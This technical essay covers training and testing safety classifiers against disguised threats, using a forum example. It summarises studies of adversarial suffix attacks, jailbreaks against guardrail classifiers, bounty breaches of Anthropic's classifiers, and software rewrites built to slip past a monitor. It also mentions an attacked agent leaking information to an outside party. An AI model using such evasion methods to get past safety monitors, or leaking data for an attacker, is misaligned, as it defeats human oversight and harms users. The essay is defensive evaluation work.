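Counterfactual pairs are another way to use examples near the boundary. The developer trains on a violation together with a minimally edited version that is permitted, like the edited texts in the English hate-speech project and GAHD. On the forum, one pair might be:

- "Kindly stay in this evening, as I shall be calling to break your legs."
- "Kindly stay in this evening, as I shall be calling to mend your fence."

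Write s for the features that the two posts share, here the courteous phrasing, and d for those that only the threat has. If the threat scores p₁ and its permitted twin scores p₀, their combined push on the weights is

(1 − p₁)(s + d) − p₀s = (1 − p₁ − p₀)s + (1 − p₁)d

When both posts score 0.5, the first term is zero and the second is 0.5d. The courteous phrasing cancels out, and the classifier learns only from the mention of broken legs. Pairs are useful because training on the threat alone would also teach the classifier to treat politeness as a sign of a threat.

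The cancellation is weak at first if both posts score far below the threshold. When both score 0.02, the push is 0.96s + 0.98d, so the first step raises the weight on courtesy almost as much as the weight on injury. The fence-mending post then starts to score too high, and its pull brings the courtesy weight back down. The classifier needs several passes to separate the two posts.

A pair teaches a classifier only how its two examples differ. If most edits swap the target of an attack and few add or remove a threat, the pairs may do little to improve the classifier's weights on threatening language. This may partly explain why the edited examples in GAHD made its classifier worse at catching direct threats.

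### Training on weak attacks to stop strong ones

One question dmz left open is how far training on weaker attacks protects a model against stronger ones. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) has the most relevant evidence because its experiments used classifiers. The researchers trained models of many sizes, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters in one family, for tasks such as spotting spam. They then attacked the models with software that added a short, usually meaningless string of characters to texts the models had classified correctly. In each round of training, they added 200 newly attacked texts to a growing pool and trained on a sample of that pool mixed with ordinary texts.

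On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. How well this protection carried over depended on how the new attack differed from the old one:

| Training attack | Test attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guided search, up to 64 steps | The same search with 128 steps | Protection held for every size of model |
| Guided search | A weaker search method | Protection held for every size of model |
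| Random strings | Guided search | Success fell from above 95% to below 75% on small models, and by less on large ones |
| String at the end of the text | String nearly at the end | Large models kept most of their protection and small ones less |
| String at the end of the text | String at the start | No size of model was reliably protected |

Moving the string to the start of the text defeated the training, but more searching alone did not. We would expect this from the two-feature example if the stronger search mostly produces strings with familiar features, while a string in a new place has a feature the model has not learned to recognise. Howe and colleagues suspect that large models gained little from random strings because such crude examples teach only that odd endings are suspicious, which a large model doesn't need to be taught.

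The theory in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) supports the same conclusion for chatbots. In this theory, training on added strings with a length on the order of √M is enough to resist an added string of length M. Ignoring the constant, training on strings of 10 units would protect against strings of 100. In experiments on real language models, attacks also succeeded more often as the square root of the test length grew relative to the training length. The long attack has the same form as the short one, so here too the training covers the relevant kind of feature.

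Results from working safety filters are mixed. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter whose developer retrains it whenever a new threat appears in its traffic. By the developer's own figures, the filter scored between 92 and 97 out of 100 on three sets of published attacks that it had never trained on. These sets reproduce known attack methods. The developer says each round of retraining teaches the filter a form or category of attack, beyond the exact wording in its traffic.

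*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports less encouraging results. It tested safety classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones written for the study, and every classifier did worse on the new prompts. One classifier's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while the smallest drop was 6.5 points. The public prompts may have been in some classifiers' training data, which would exaggerate the drop, and the new prompts may have been harder.

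In all these studies, a stronger attack is one that uses more search, a longer string or a less familiar method. None of them kept the method of attack the same while varying how much harm the text describes, which is how a sneer differs from a disguised threat. The results give some reason to expect that training on disguised insults would help against threats disguised the same way, but less reason to expect that it would help against threats disguised in a new way.

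The forum could test this. Its writers would use each disguise twice, once for a clear insult and once for a clear threat of injury. The forum would train one copy of the classifier on the insults and another on an equal number of the threats, then compare how both copies score new threats in the same disguises. If the scores are equally high, the forum can spare its writers from writing most of the threats. If the copy trained on insults still scores the threats at 0.02, the forum will need people to write threats, since more insults won't replace them.

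## Setting the mix of the training set

Once labellers have checked the posts, the forum has to set the balance between violations and permitted text in the training set, and then decide which posts to include in each group. If it uses everything it has, the mix will reflect whatever its writers found easiest to produce.

### The ratio of violations to permitted text

Suppose the forum trains on equal numbers of violations and permitted posts, then doubles the number of permitted posts by adding more of the same kinds. This halves the odds that a training post of any given kind is a violation. A classifier that learns these odds accurately will therefore halve p/(1 − p) for every post. Doubling the number of violations instead would double p/(1 − p).

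| Score with equal numbers | After doubling permitted posts | After doubling violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

With the forum's threshold at 0.50, adding violations to the training set would lead the classifier to catch the plain threat that now scores 0.47, and adding permitted posts would lead it to release anything that now scores 0.60. Neither change would much affect the polite threat that scores 0.02. Changing the ratio therefore works much like moving the threshold, and it cannot fix cases where the classifier confidently misses a violation.

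Upsampling, or showing the classifier the same example several times per pass through the data, changes the mix without anyone writing new examples. If the forum shows each serious threat three times, it triples the odds the classifier gives that a similar post is a serious threat. This helps when a band is so rare that the rest of the data outweighs it. But the copies add no new disguises, and they triple the influence of any wrong label. Redwood repeated its adversarial examples several times in training and saw almost no effect.

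### A third class for disputed text

A developer can also vary the ratio to find the texts whose classification depends on it. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of safety classifiers that Alibaba's Qwen team trained on 1.19 million prompts and chatbot replies. In early experiments, the team went from equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples to twice as many safe ones, and the classifier began to pass some borderline texts that it had previously called unsafe. The report gives no figures for this change, but the table above would lead us to expect it.

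The team used the effect to create a "controversial" class, which it defines as content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application:

1. Split the training data into two halves.
2. On the first half, train a strict model with extra unsafe examples and a loose model with extra safe ones.
3. Have both models label the second half.
4. Mark a text as controversial if the two models disagree.
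5. Swap the halves and repeat.

(One passage gives the strict model the extra safe examples, which contradicts the team's own finding about ratios.)

This procedure finds texts that score near a threshold, but people would not always consider them borderline. A plain death threat would be labelled "controversial" if it happened to score between the two models' thresholds. The report also calls its three classes severity levels, but the harm in a disputed remark can be trivial or deadly. The final labels come from a vote, and if the two models can outvote the original label, a violation that both confidently miss would enter the training data as safe.

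Developers using the finished classifier can block controversial text (strict mode) or pass it (loose mode). The team compared a mid-sized version with one trained on two classes. The table gives F1 scores for three sets of prompts and an average over all seven sets, calculated from the published scores.

| Test set | Two classes | Three classes, strict | Three classes, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
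| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Average of seven | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |

The third class brought no gain on average when either mode was used for every test set. Picking the better mode for each set raises the average to 89.4, because some sets follow much stricter rules than others. A developer who knows how strict its own rule is could choose the mode in advance. But the two-class model had only one setting in this comparison, and adjusting its threshold for each test set might have produced a similar gain. The scores also don't show how much of each gain came from fewer misses and how much from less over-blocking, because F1 combines the two.

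### Why violations need matching near misses

Suppose 300 of the violations in the forum's training set contain the word "kill", but only 15 of the permitted posts do. A post with that word is then a violation 95% of the time, so the classifier can do well on this data by blocking on the word alone. On the live forum, members might write 1,000 posts a day that contain it, of which 10 are threats and the rest are remarks such as "that joke killed me". The classifier would block all 1,000. If the forum adds 285 harmless posts with the word to the training set, the word appears in as many permitted posts as violations, and the classifier has to use other features to separate the threats from the jokes.

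A pool of random permitted posts would correct this only slowly, because few of them contain the word. Two recent projects wrote near misses on purpose. The Qwen team paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake", so that the classifier would not treat "make" as a warning sign. That pair does not teach the classifier that a question about bombs can be harmless. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write harmless sentences around dangerous words, such as one about a programmer who killed a hanging process. The forum needs both kinds, because its classifier could learn to rely on either the courteous phrasing of a threat or the mention of broken legs.

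Sharma and colleagues measured what happens without such examples. They trained Anthropic's classifiers on text that a language model had generated from a "constitution", a written list of restricted and permitted topics. For a classifier of chemical-weapons content, the restricted topics included making and dispersing listed chemicals, and the permitted ones included school chemistry, cooking and soap. The model wrote requests on each topic and answered them. The team then made more examples by translating and rewording this text and adding known jailbreaks.

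In one experiment, the team removed the text generated from the permitted list but kept a fixed pool of other harmless text. Including the generated text had improved detection of attacks by more than 40%. Removing it led to missed attacks because the team chooses its thresholds to limit over-blocking. A classifier trained without harmless chemistry gives some of it high scores, so the developer has to raise the threshold to let that text through, which lets more attacks through too. If the developer left the threshold alone, the classifier would over-block instead. Removing the text also changed the ratio of harmful to harmless examples, but resetting the threshold should have undone most of that effect.

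The permitted list had three parts: harmless chemistry, harmless requests about other subjects, and harmful requests about other subjects, such as how to make a fake ID. The last group counted as permitted because the classifiers were meant to detect only chemical weapons. Leaving out any of the three parts made detection worse, especially for the classifier that checks the chatbot's answers, and no single part mattered most for both classifiers. On the forum, the equivalent of the fake ID request would be a post that breaks a different rule, such as spam.

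Near misses can also be too close to violations. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to generate attacks and harmless counterparts for training. They left both out of the chemistry classifier's training set because the supposedly harmless examples were so close to the restricted topics that they made the labels noisy. A near miss should resemble a violation in wording or subject but be clearly permissible to a human reader.

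Over-blocking fell sharply between versions. The prototype that outside attackers tested refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chatbot. An improved version for the same broad class of weapons refused about 1.74%. The chemistry classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. They blocked 95% of attacks of kinds held out of training, while the chatbot without classifiers blocked 14%. The 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, refused 0.05% of queries in its trial. None of these drops measures the effect of the mix alone. Between the prototype and the improved version, for example, the team expanded the permitted list, reset the thresholds and added more ways of rewording the data.

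Averages over all traffic also don't show where over-blocking happens. The chemistry classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one general exam set but 26% of those in a set of very difficult ones. Larger classifiers wrongly blocked fewer of these questions at the same level of detection, so some of the problem was limited understanding of chemistry. Early tests suggested that it could also help to find the permitted topics that one version over-blocked, add them to the list and retrain. The forum could do the same with blocked posts that are restored on appeal.

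### Training with severity levels

Even in a balanced set, most of the violations can be mild. Yin and colleagues trained BingoGuard, which classifies chatbot requests and replies, on data that separates four levels of harm. For invasions of privacy, a level 1 reply discusses the problem in general terms, while a level 4 reply gives actionable instructions that could harm many people.

Their training set has 54,897 examples. The 35,575 requests are split almost evenly between unsafe (18,109) and safe (17,466), and the team cut back common topics such as violent crime so that they would not dominate. Another 16,722 examples are replies labelled safe or unsafe, and the remaining 2,600 train the model to label a reply's severity.

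To get replies at each level, the team had language models rewrite harmful replies four ways, and people chose the rewrites that fitted the definitions. The team then trained a separate generator on each level's examples. Next, it trained a first classifier and tested it on the generators' replies, starting with level 4 and working down to level 2. The team replaced easier examples in the training set with replies that the classifier labeled safe, leaving out any that two other safety classifiers also labeled safe. This made the training set harder without changing its size.

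The table gives miss rates on the project's own test set of 988 replies.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BingoGuard | 80.7% | 24.8% | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4o | 78.9% | 31.5% | 6.6% | 6.7% |
| WildGuard | 93.5% | 50.0% | 14.0% | 16.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89.8% | 53.6% | 22.7% | 24.7% |

BingoGuard missed the fewest replies at every level above the first. It had an advantage because the examples used to train its generators came from the same rewriting process as the test set. The table does not measure over-blocking.

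Yin and colleagues credit severity levels in training with much better detection, but their own comparison points to the harder examples:

| Version | Harmful replies caught | Average F1 on three public test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.2% | 84.1 |
| Without replacing easy examples | 75.9% | 82.1 |
| Without the task of naming severity | 78.9% | 84.5 |

Having the classifier label severity barely changed what it detected. The severity levels may still have helped indirectly, by giving the team a range of candidate replies in which to look for misses. Labeling severity is also useful for setting filters, because the classifier's ordinary score doesn't reliably reflect severity. For 80 of the 279 requests that had several replies, BingoGuard's scores did not rank the replies in order of severity.

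The team left level 1 replies out of the safe-or-unsafe training, which explains the high miss rate at that level. Including them improved results on the team's own test but worsened results on other tests, possibly because other developers' rules permit such mild content. Leaving them out is reasonable if nobody needs to block that content. The forum wants to block clear insults, so it should keep them in training and leave out only the remarks its labellers cannot agree on.

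### Can language models replace the writers?

Most of the text in these three projects came from language models, which can produce far more of it than paid writers. But ordinary chatbots are a poor source of severe violations because their developers have trained them to refuse. To get around this, the Qwen team used models that had not yet had safety training, Yin and colleagues trained theirs on harmful examples, and Sharma and colleagues used a version of Claude without harmlessness training, though they still had to filter out refusals. None of the three projects compared the severity of its generated examples with that of human-written ones.

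A generated attack can be milder than the comment it starts from. In an example from Lal and colleagues, a model was meant to turn an angry comment into a new kind of abuse, but it only replaced a swear word with "insane". When the team used other kinds of comments to generate attacks on people's identity, the method that fooled the classifier most often (57% of the time) produced an identity attack only 4% of the time. These figures come from small samples, and the language model that wrote the attacks also judged the kind of harm.

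Generated text may also become stereotyped. Yin and colleagues measured how much the replies in their test set repeat one another's wording, with higher scores meaning more repetition. Replies at the middle levels, 2 and 3, scored 0.22 and 0.26. The most serious replies, at level 4, were slightly less varied and scored 0.29. The Qwen team encouraged variety by giving its model lists of keywords, such as "TNT" for explosives. This produces many requests that name an explosive, but perhaps few that avoid naming one, as a disguised request would.

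*Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (Saha, Halder and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim for doing without people. Small chatbots were trained to be safer in a loop where one model writes attacks on the chatbot's current weaknesses and others score its answers. On a group of attack prompts, these chatbots were 17.1% safer than those trained on about 70,000 human-annotated examples, with as little as an eleventh of the data. However, the generated attacks targeted each chatbot's weaknesses, while the human data was fixed in advance. The advantage may therefore come from targeting current failures, which paid writers can also do. The study also concerns how chatbots answer, so it is only indirect evidence about classifiers.

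People are still better than models at interpreting hard cases. Ferrao and colleagues compared descriptions of what a user was trying to obtain. Two people's descriptions of the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same meaning, while descriptions by Llama-3.1-8B had a similarity of only 0.50 to the human ones. A larger model might do better, but a model that both writes and labels disguised requests may make the same mistake in both steps.

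The forum could sensibly pay people to find new disguises and write the most serious threats, and use models to translate them, vary the details and draft near misses. Labellers would still have to check samples of the generated text for the right severity as well as the right label.

### Dividing up 10,000 examples

Suppose the forum's training set will hold 10,000 examples, 4,000 of them violations. If the violations were in the same proportions as on the live forum, nearly all of them would be insults. To take harm into account, the forum needs estimates of how common each band is, how much harm a miss does, and how quickly more examples reduce misses.

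Assume that a band with n different training examples has a miss rate of 1/√n, and that examples in one band don't help with the others. If f is the number of violations in a band per 100 on the forum and c is the cost of missing one, the total cost of misses is

total cost = f₁c₁/√n₁ + f₂c₂/√n₂ + f₃c₃/√n₃

Adding one example to a band lowers this total by about fc/(2n^(3/2)). In the best split, this reduction is the same in every band, since otherwise the forum could lower the total further by moving an example from one band to another. The number of examples in each band should therefore be proportional to (fc)^(2/3).

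| Band | Per 100 violations | Cost of a miss | Examples, split by frequency | Examples, split by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear insult | 90 | 1 | 3,600 (1.7% missed) | 540 (4.3% missed) |
| Threat to property or job | 8 | 20 | 320 (5.6% missed) | 790 (3.6% missed) |
| Threat of serious injury or death | 2 | 500 | 80 (11.2% missed) | 2,670 (1.9% missed) |

The classifier would miss more than twice as many insults under the second split, but the total cost of misses per 100 violations would fall from about 122 to 29. The full training set could then be:

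| Part of the training set | Examples |
|---|---|
| Clear insults | 540 |
| Threats to property or job | 790 |
| Threats of serious injury or death | 2,670 |
| Safe near misses, one for each violation | 4,000 |
| Posts that break only other rules | 500 |
| Permitted posts that an earlier version blocked | 500 |
| Ordinary conversation | 1,000 |

All the inputs are assumptions. The forum can estimate the frequencies by labelling a random sample of posts, but the sample would have to be large because serious threats are so rare. The harm assigned to each kind of error is a judgement, and it greatly affects the result. If missing a serious threat counts as 50 instead of 500, the formula assigns 1,210 examples to that band. The square-root rule is a convenient guess, and the forum should replace it with miss rates from classifiers trained on different amounts of data. The experiments by Sharma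 and colleagues support including several kinds of permitted text, but none of the three projects tested whether one near miss per violation is the right number.

Writing 2,670 serious threats at half an hour each would take 1,335 hours, more than three times the 400 hours in the forum's earlier budget. With 300 hours for this band, the forum's writers could produce 600. The forum could fill the rest of the band with plain threats from its older data, model-written variations and repeats. But if none of these added anything new, the formula would predict a miss rate of 4.1% instead of 1.9%.

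Violations make up 40% of this training set but perhaps 1% of live posts. If the examples were otherwise typical of the forum, a score of 0.50 would mean only about a 1.5% chance that a live post breaks the rule. The forum should therefore choose a new threshold after training, using a sample of real posts and a limit on over-blocking. Sharma and colleagues did this for their chemistry classifiers, allowing at most 5% over-blocking on one set of single questions from real users. The forum probably needs a much lower limit, since 5% over-blocking would mean blocking one in twenty harmless posts.

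## Testing whether the worst failures are gone

The forum can judge its finished collection by counting the confirmed posts in each severity band, the different disguises those posts use, and the posts that scored far below the threshold. If only 40 of 5,000 posts are serious threats, and those 40 use only three disguises, the forum has mostly collected insults. A classifier trained on a good collection can still miss serious threats, so the forum has to test the classifier separately.

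### How much a random sample can show

The simplest test is to label a random sample of text and count the classifier's misses. Redwood's classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries, a miss rate of 0.08%, but another sample of the same size might have contained no misses, or five. The 95% confidence interval for the average number of misses in a sample of this size is 0.24 to 7.2, which corresponds to a miss rate of about 0.01% to 0.30%.

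A classifier can have no misses in a test and still have a nonzero miss rate. If the true miss rate is r, the chance of no misses among n violations is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/r, so a developer needs about that many violations without a miss to be 95% confident that the rate is below r. The last column of the table below assumes that 2.4% of passages contain a violation, as in Redwood's random test set.

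| Miss rate to rule out | Violations needed, with no misses | Random passages to label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 12,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 120,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 12 million |

Serious threats are much rarer on the forum. If 1% of posts break the rule and 2% of those are serious threats, the forum would have to label 1.5 million posts to show that the classifier misses fewer than 1 in 100 serious threats. It could save work by labelling only posts that other software flags, but it would then overlook any threat that both the software and the classifier miss. Even a huge random sample contains only what members ordinarily write, which may include very few deliberately disguised threats.

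### Measuring how hard the classifier is to beat

Because random tests are so expensive, Ziegler and colleagues proposed instead measuring how often a classifier misses the adversarial examples in existing collections and how hard it is to find a new one.

The usual measure of difficulty is the average time per success, including the hours spent on failed attempts. Multiplying this by the hourly wage gives the cost per success. Redwood fixed the hours spent on each classifier rather than the number of successes, partly because fixing the number of successes could have biased the comparison if some writers were better against particular classifiers. The estimate is rough when there are few successes. If writers spend 100 hours without a success, the forum can be 95% confident only that the average time is above about 33 hours.

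The success rate per attempt is easier to record, but it depends on what counts as an attempt, and a low rate can be misleading. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) therefore recommends plotting successes against the number of requests an attacker makes. It also recommends reporting severity and cost separately from the success rate instead of combining them in a single figure.

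A developer can also run stored attacks through a new classifier, which takes almost no effort. The attacks must have been aimed at some other model, because a classifier by definition misses every attack that succeeded against it. Even then, the comparison favours the new classifier, because writers chose those posts for getting past the old one, and any model that makes slightly different errors will catch some of them. The forum can estimate this effect by retraining the old classifier on the same data from a different random starting point and counting how many stored attacks the copy catches.

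Anthropic's tests for *Constitutional Classifiers++* counted only high-risk breaches. Attackers tried to get a chatbot to answer eight forbidden questions about weapons. A breach was high-risk if a single attack got answers to more than five of the questions, and each of those answers met at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer. The 95% intervals below are calculated from the published counts and assume the breaches are independent.

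| System | Queries | High-risk breaches | Breaches per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 (10 to 32) |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 (1 to 32) |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 (3 to 21) |
| Final system, with a probe as the first stage | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28) |

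The trend is encouraging, but the counts are too small to establish it. If the first and last systems were equally easy to breach, the last would still look this much better about 15% of the time. The results also depend heavily on the attackers. Nobody in the bounty programme found a single method that got the third system to answer all eight questions in detail, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

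### When the average improves and the worst stays the same

All these measures can mislead when they pool mild and serious violations. In the invented test below, the forum's writers spend 100 hours attacking the old classifier and 100 attacking the new one. The forum assigns 40 of each 100 hours to insults and 30 to each kind of threat.

| Band | Misses found, old | Misses found, new | Time per miss, old | Time per miss, new |
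|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear insult | 160 | 60 | 15 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Threat to property or job | 60 | 40 | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Threat of serious injury or death | 20 | 20 | 90 minutes | 90 minutes |
| All bands | 240 | 120 | 25 minutes | 50 minutes |

The average attack time doubles, as it did in Redwood's test, and so does the average cost per success, but serious threats still get through as easily as before.

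Testing on stored attacks can be falsely reassuring in the same way. Suppose the new classifier misses 20 of the 220 stored insults and lesser threats, and 18 of the 20 serious threats. Its overall miss rate is 16%, but its miss rate on serious threats is 90%. The success rate per attempt can also change when the classifier hasn't. If one sneer in five gets through but only one serious threat in fifty, the classifier will look ten times weaker when writers switch from serious threats to sneers.

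Separating the bands leaves fewer misses in each. With 20 misses by each classifier, the true time per serious miss could have halved or nearly doubled. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, the forum would need about 45 misses by the old classifier, or roughly 70 hours of attacks on serious threats for each classifier. Differences between writers would raise that figure.

### Evaluations that separate levels of harm

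Several recent evaluations report results by type or degree of harm, and they don't agree on whether the worst content is the best protected.

*Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 safety classifiers on more than 100,000 examples based on published safety policies. It also took texts that the five most advanced classifiers all caught and added strings designed to fool them. The attacks' success rates ranged from 19.8% against WildGuard to 92.8% against Granite Guardian. On texts based on the EU's AI Act, the attacks succeeded less often for practices that the law prohibits than for less strictly regulated ones, and almost never against WildGuard. However, severity here depends on the category, so a trivial example of a prohibited practice counts as severe.

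The results for chatbots in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) are less reassuring. Without attacks, the chatbots gave unsafe responses to only 1.56% of prompts about violent crime, the lowest rate of any hazard. With attacks, that rate rose by 15.11 percentage points, the largest increase of any hazard. The rate for indiscriminate weapons rose from 3.65% to about 18%, while the rate for sexual content fell slightly from 20.31%. Violent crime and sexual content therefore had almost the same rate under attack, although tests with only plain prompts would have suggested that the chatbots were far better protected against violent crime.

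Even without attacks, detection does not always improve with severity. On Yin and colleagues' test set of 988 replies, an older classifier, LlamaGuard 2, missed 26.6% of replies at the second-highest severity level and 34.4% at the highest. In other tests, classifiers do worst on the middle category. *ReasoningShield* (2025) reports that a classifier for language models' written reasoning had F1 scores of 93.0 on safe text, 82.4 on potentially harmful text and 91.9 on harmful text. The pooled score of such a classifier could rise considerably even if it improved only on potentially harmful text.

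*Case as Judge* (2026) reports the lowest recall of any class as well as the average, which keeps a strong result on one class from hiding a weak one on another. The forum's lowest recall might be for insults, so the forum should publish the miss rate for every band.

FlexBench, a test set that Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, introduced, has 2,000 prompts and 2,000 chatbot replies. Half are benign, and the rest are divided equally among four levels of severity. The researchers scored each classifier under three rules. The strict rule counts all four levels as violations, the moderate rule the top three, and the loose rule only the top two. They reset each open classifier's threshold for each rule, using separate validation data. These are the F1 scores on prompts:

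| Classifier | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| WildGuard | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 |
| BingoGuard | 81.8 | 72.5 | 68.3 |
| FlexGuard, trained to score severity | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |

F1 falls when violations are rarer, and violations make up 50% of the prompts under the strict rule but 25% under the loose one. A classifier that missed 10% of violations and wrongly blocked 20% of the other prompts under both rules would score 86 under the strict rule and 72 under the loose one. The falling scores therefore don't establish that most classifiers are worst at severe content. The comparison between classifiers is fairer because they all face the same prompts, and it favours training on severity, but it doesn't show how many of the most extreme prompts each one missed.

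Graded scales are also spreading to tests of other AI systems. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) graded the actions of AI agents (models that can use software tools) on a seven-level scale. The grade depends on whether an action can be undone, whether it affects other parties and whether it gives the agent more access. One defence had an attack success rate of zero but still let an agent leak information to an outside party. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) graded chatbot failures on four levels and found that a new training method made the remaining failures less severe. Its scale combines severity with likelihood, as Redwood's ratings did.

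### A better test

The forum could test a new classifier as follows:

1. Hire writers whose posts are not in the training data.
2. Before training, choose some disguises at random and keep every post that uses them out of the training set.
3. Set the old and new classifiers to the same over-blocking rate on ordinary posts.
4. Ask the writers for the most serious violation they can get past the threshold that the live forum will use, and assign each writer to one of the classifiers at random each day without saying which.
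5. Have several people judge whether each successful post breaks the rule and rate its severity, without knowing which classifier it beat.
6. Report the hours per miss in each severity band, and the miss rate on the withheld disguises.
7. Measure over-blocking on safe near misses that use the same disguises.

The instruction to maximise severity is right here because the forum wants to know the worst thing that still gets through. If it also wants reliable figures for insults, it should set aside separate hours for testing them.

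Developers already use parts of this procedure. For one comparison in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic used about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work was not used in training. It set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of a collection of real conversations, so none could score better just by blocking more. But when the team combined two classifiers, it chose their relative weights on the same test data, so that result is slightly optimistic. Guo and colleagues kept some attacks out of training and tested separately for needless refusals.

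The forum should withhold whole families of disguise from training, because a random split would put near-copies of the same disguise in both training and test data. A classifier trained on courteous threats may catch a slightly more formal one without having learned anything about other disguises.

Near misses need their own test because ordinary traffic contains so few of them. If one post in 1,000 is unusually courteous, a classifier that blocks all of them adds only 0.1 percentage points to the forum's over-blocking rate. The same classifier would fail on every post in a test set of courteous but harmless posts. Kang and colleagues built this kind of test by having a language model rewrite each unsafe example as a safe one on the same topic.

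### Stronger classifier or milder attacks?

If successful posts become milder after retraining, the classifier may have learned to catch serious threats, or the writers may have stopped trying them. The forum can look for evidence of each:

| Evidence | If the classifier is stronger | If the writers have drifted |
|---|---|---|
| Serious posts that beat the old classifier and stayed out of training | The new classifier catches most | The new classifier still misses most |
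| Time per miss when writers must submit serious threats | Rises | Stays about the same |
| Severity of writers' first drafts, including failed attempts | Stays high | Falls |

The first drafts are especially informative, and the forum can save them automatically. If a writer starts with a death threat, fails for an hour and ends with a sneer, that threat was hard to disguise, but an attempt that starts with a sneer gives no evidence about threats. Both changes can happen at once, so the classifier may have improved by less than the pooled attack time suggests.

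The forum can also rule out drift by not counting milder attacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a test in which software rewrites harmful requests to get them past a monitor. A rewrite succeeds only if it gets past the monitor and another model, judging against the original request, rates the chatbot's response at least as harmful as the baseline. The forum's posts have no chatbot response to grade, so people would have to compare each disguised threat with the one the forum supplied. This keeps severity constant but tests only the threats the forum supplies.

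### Choosing the threshold by cost

A wrong block annoys a member, while a missed threat may get somebody hurt. If p is the probability that a post breaks the rule, the forum should block the post when

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a wrong block

which is the same as

p > cost of a wrong block / (cost of a wrong block + cost of a miss)

If a wrong block costs 1 and the costs of a miss are those the forum used to divide up its training set, the cut-offs are:

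| Possible violation | Cost of a miss | Block when the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Clear insult | 1 | 50% |
| Threat to property or job | 20 | 4.8% |
| Threat of serious injury or death | 500 | 0.2% |

A classifier with one score for all violations can't apply three cut-offs. A post with a 10% chance of being an insult should stay up, because the expected loss is 0.1 from passing it and 0.9 from blocking it. But a post with a 1% chance of being a death threat should come down, because passing it has an expected loss of 5. The forum therefore needs a separate probability for each band, and it can't infer these from a general score. Yin and colleagues found that two classifiers gave harmful replies an average "unsafe" probability above 0.9 at every severity level.

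The rule also requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 20% of the posts given a probability of 0.20 are violations. The forum's raw scores are too high for live traffic because violations make up 40% of its training set but perhaps 1% of live posts. If this difference is the only distortion, the forum can correct for it by multiplying the odds by about 0.015. A raw score of 0.985 then corresponds to a live probability of 50%.

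Checking calibration near the 0.2% cut-off takes a lot of labelling, since 5,000 posts with that probability should contain only about ten serious threats. A rougher check uses the posts the forum blocks as possible serious threats. Each should have a probability above 0.2%, so if fewer than 1 in 500 are serious threats, the probabilities are too high.

Many developers choose thresholds in other ways. Ding and colleagues picked the threshold with the highest F1 on validation data, without weighing the harm of missed violations against that of false alarms. On the strict version of their test, Llama Guard 3 scored 66.7 for both prompts and replies. If half the examples are violations, a classifier that flags everything gets the same score, so the chosen threshold may have blocked nearly everything. Other classifiers flag too little: the 19 that Kang and colleagues tested on social media content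 had an average precision of 70% but an average recall of only 48%. On average they missed more than half of the violations, which may be tolerable for insults but not for death threats.

A classifier calibrated on ordinary posts can also give the wrong probabilities for disguised ones. If the new classifier gives an unfamiliar, politely worded threat a raw score of 0.02, the correction for live traffic converts that score to a probability of about 0.03%, below even the cut-off for serious threats. The forum would allow the post, and its calibration check would probably miss the mistake, because such posts are a tiny fraction of those with scores that low.
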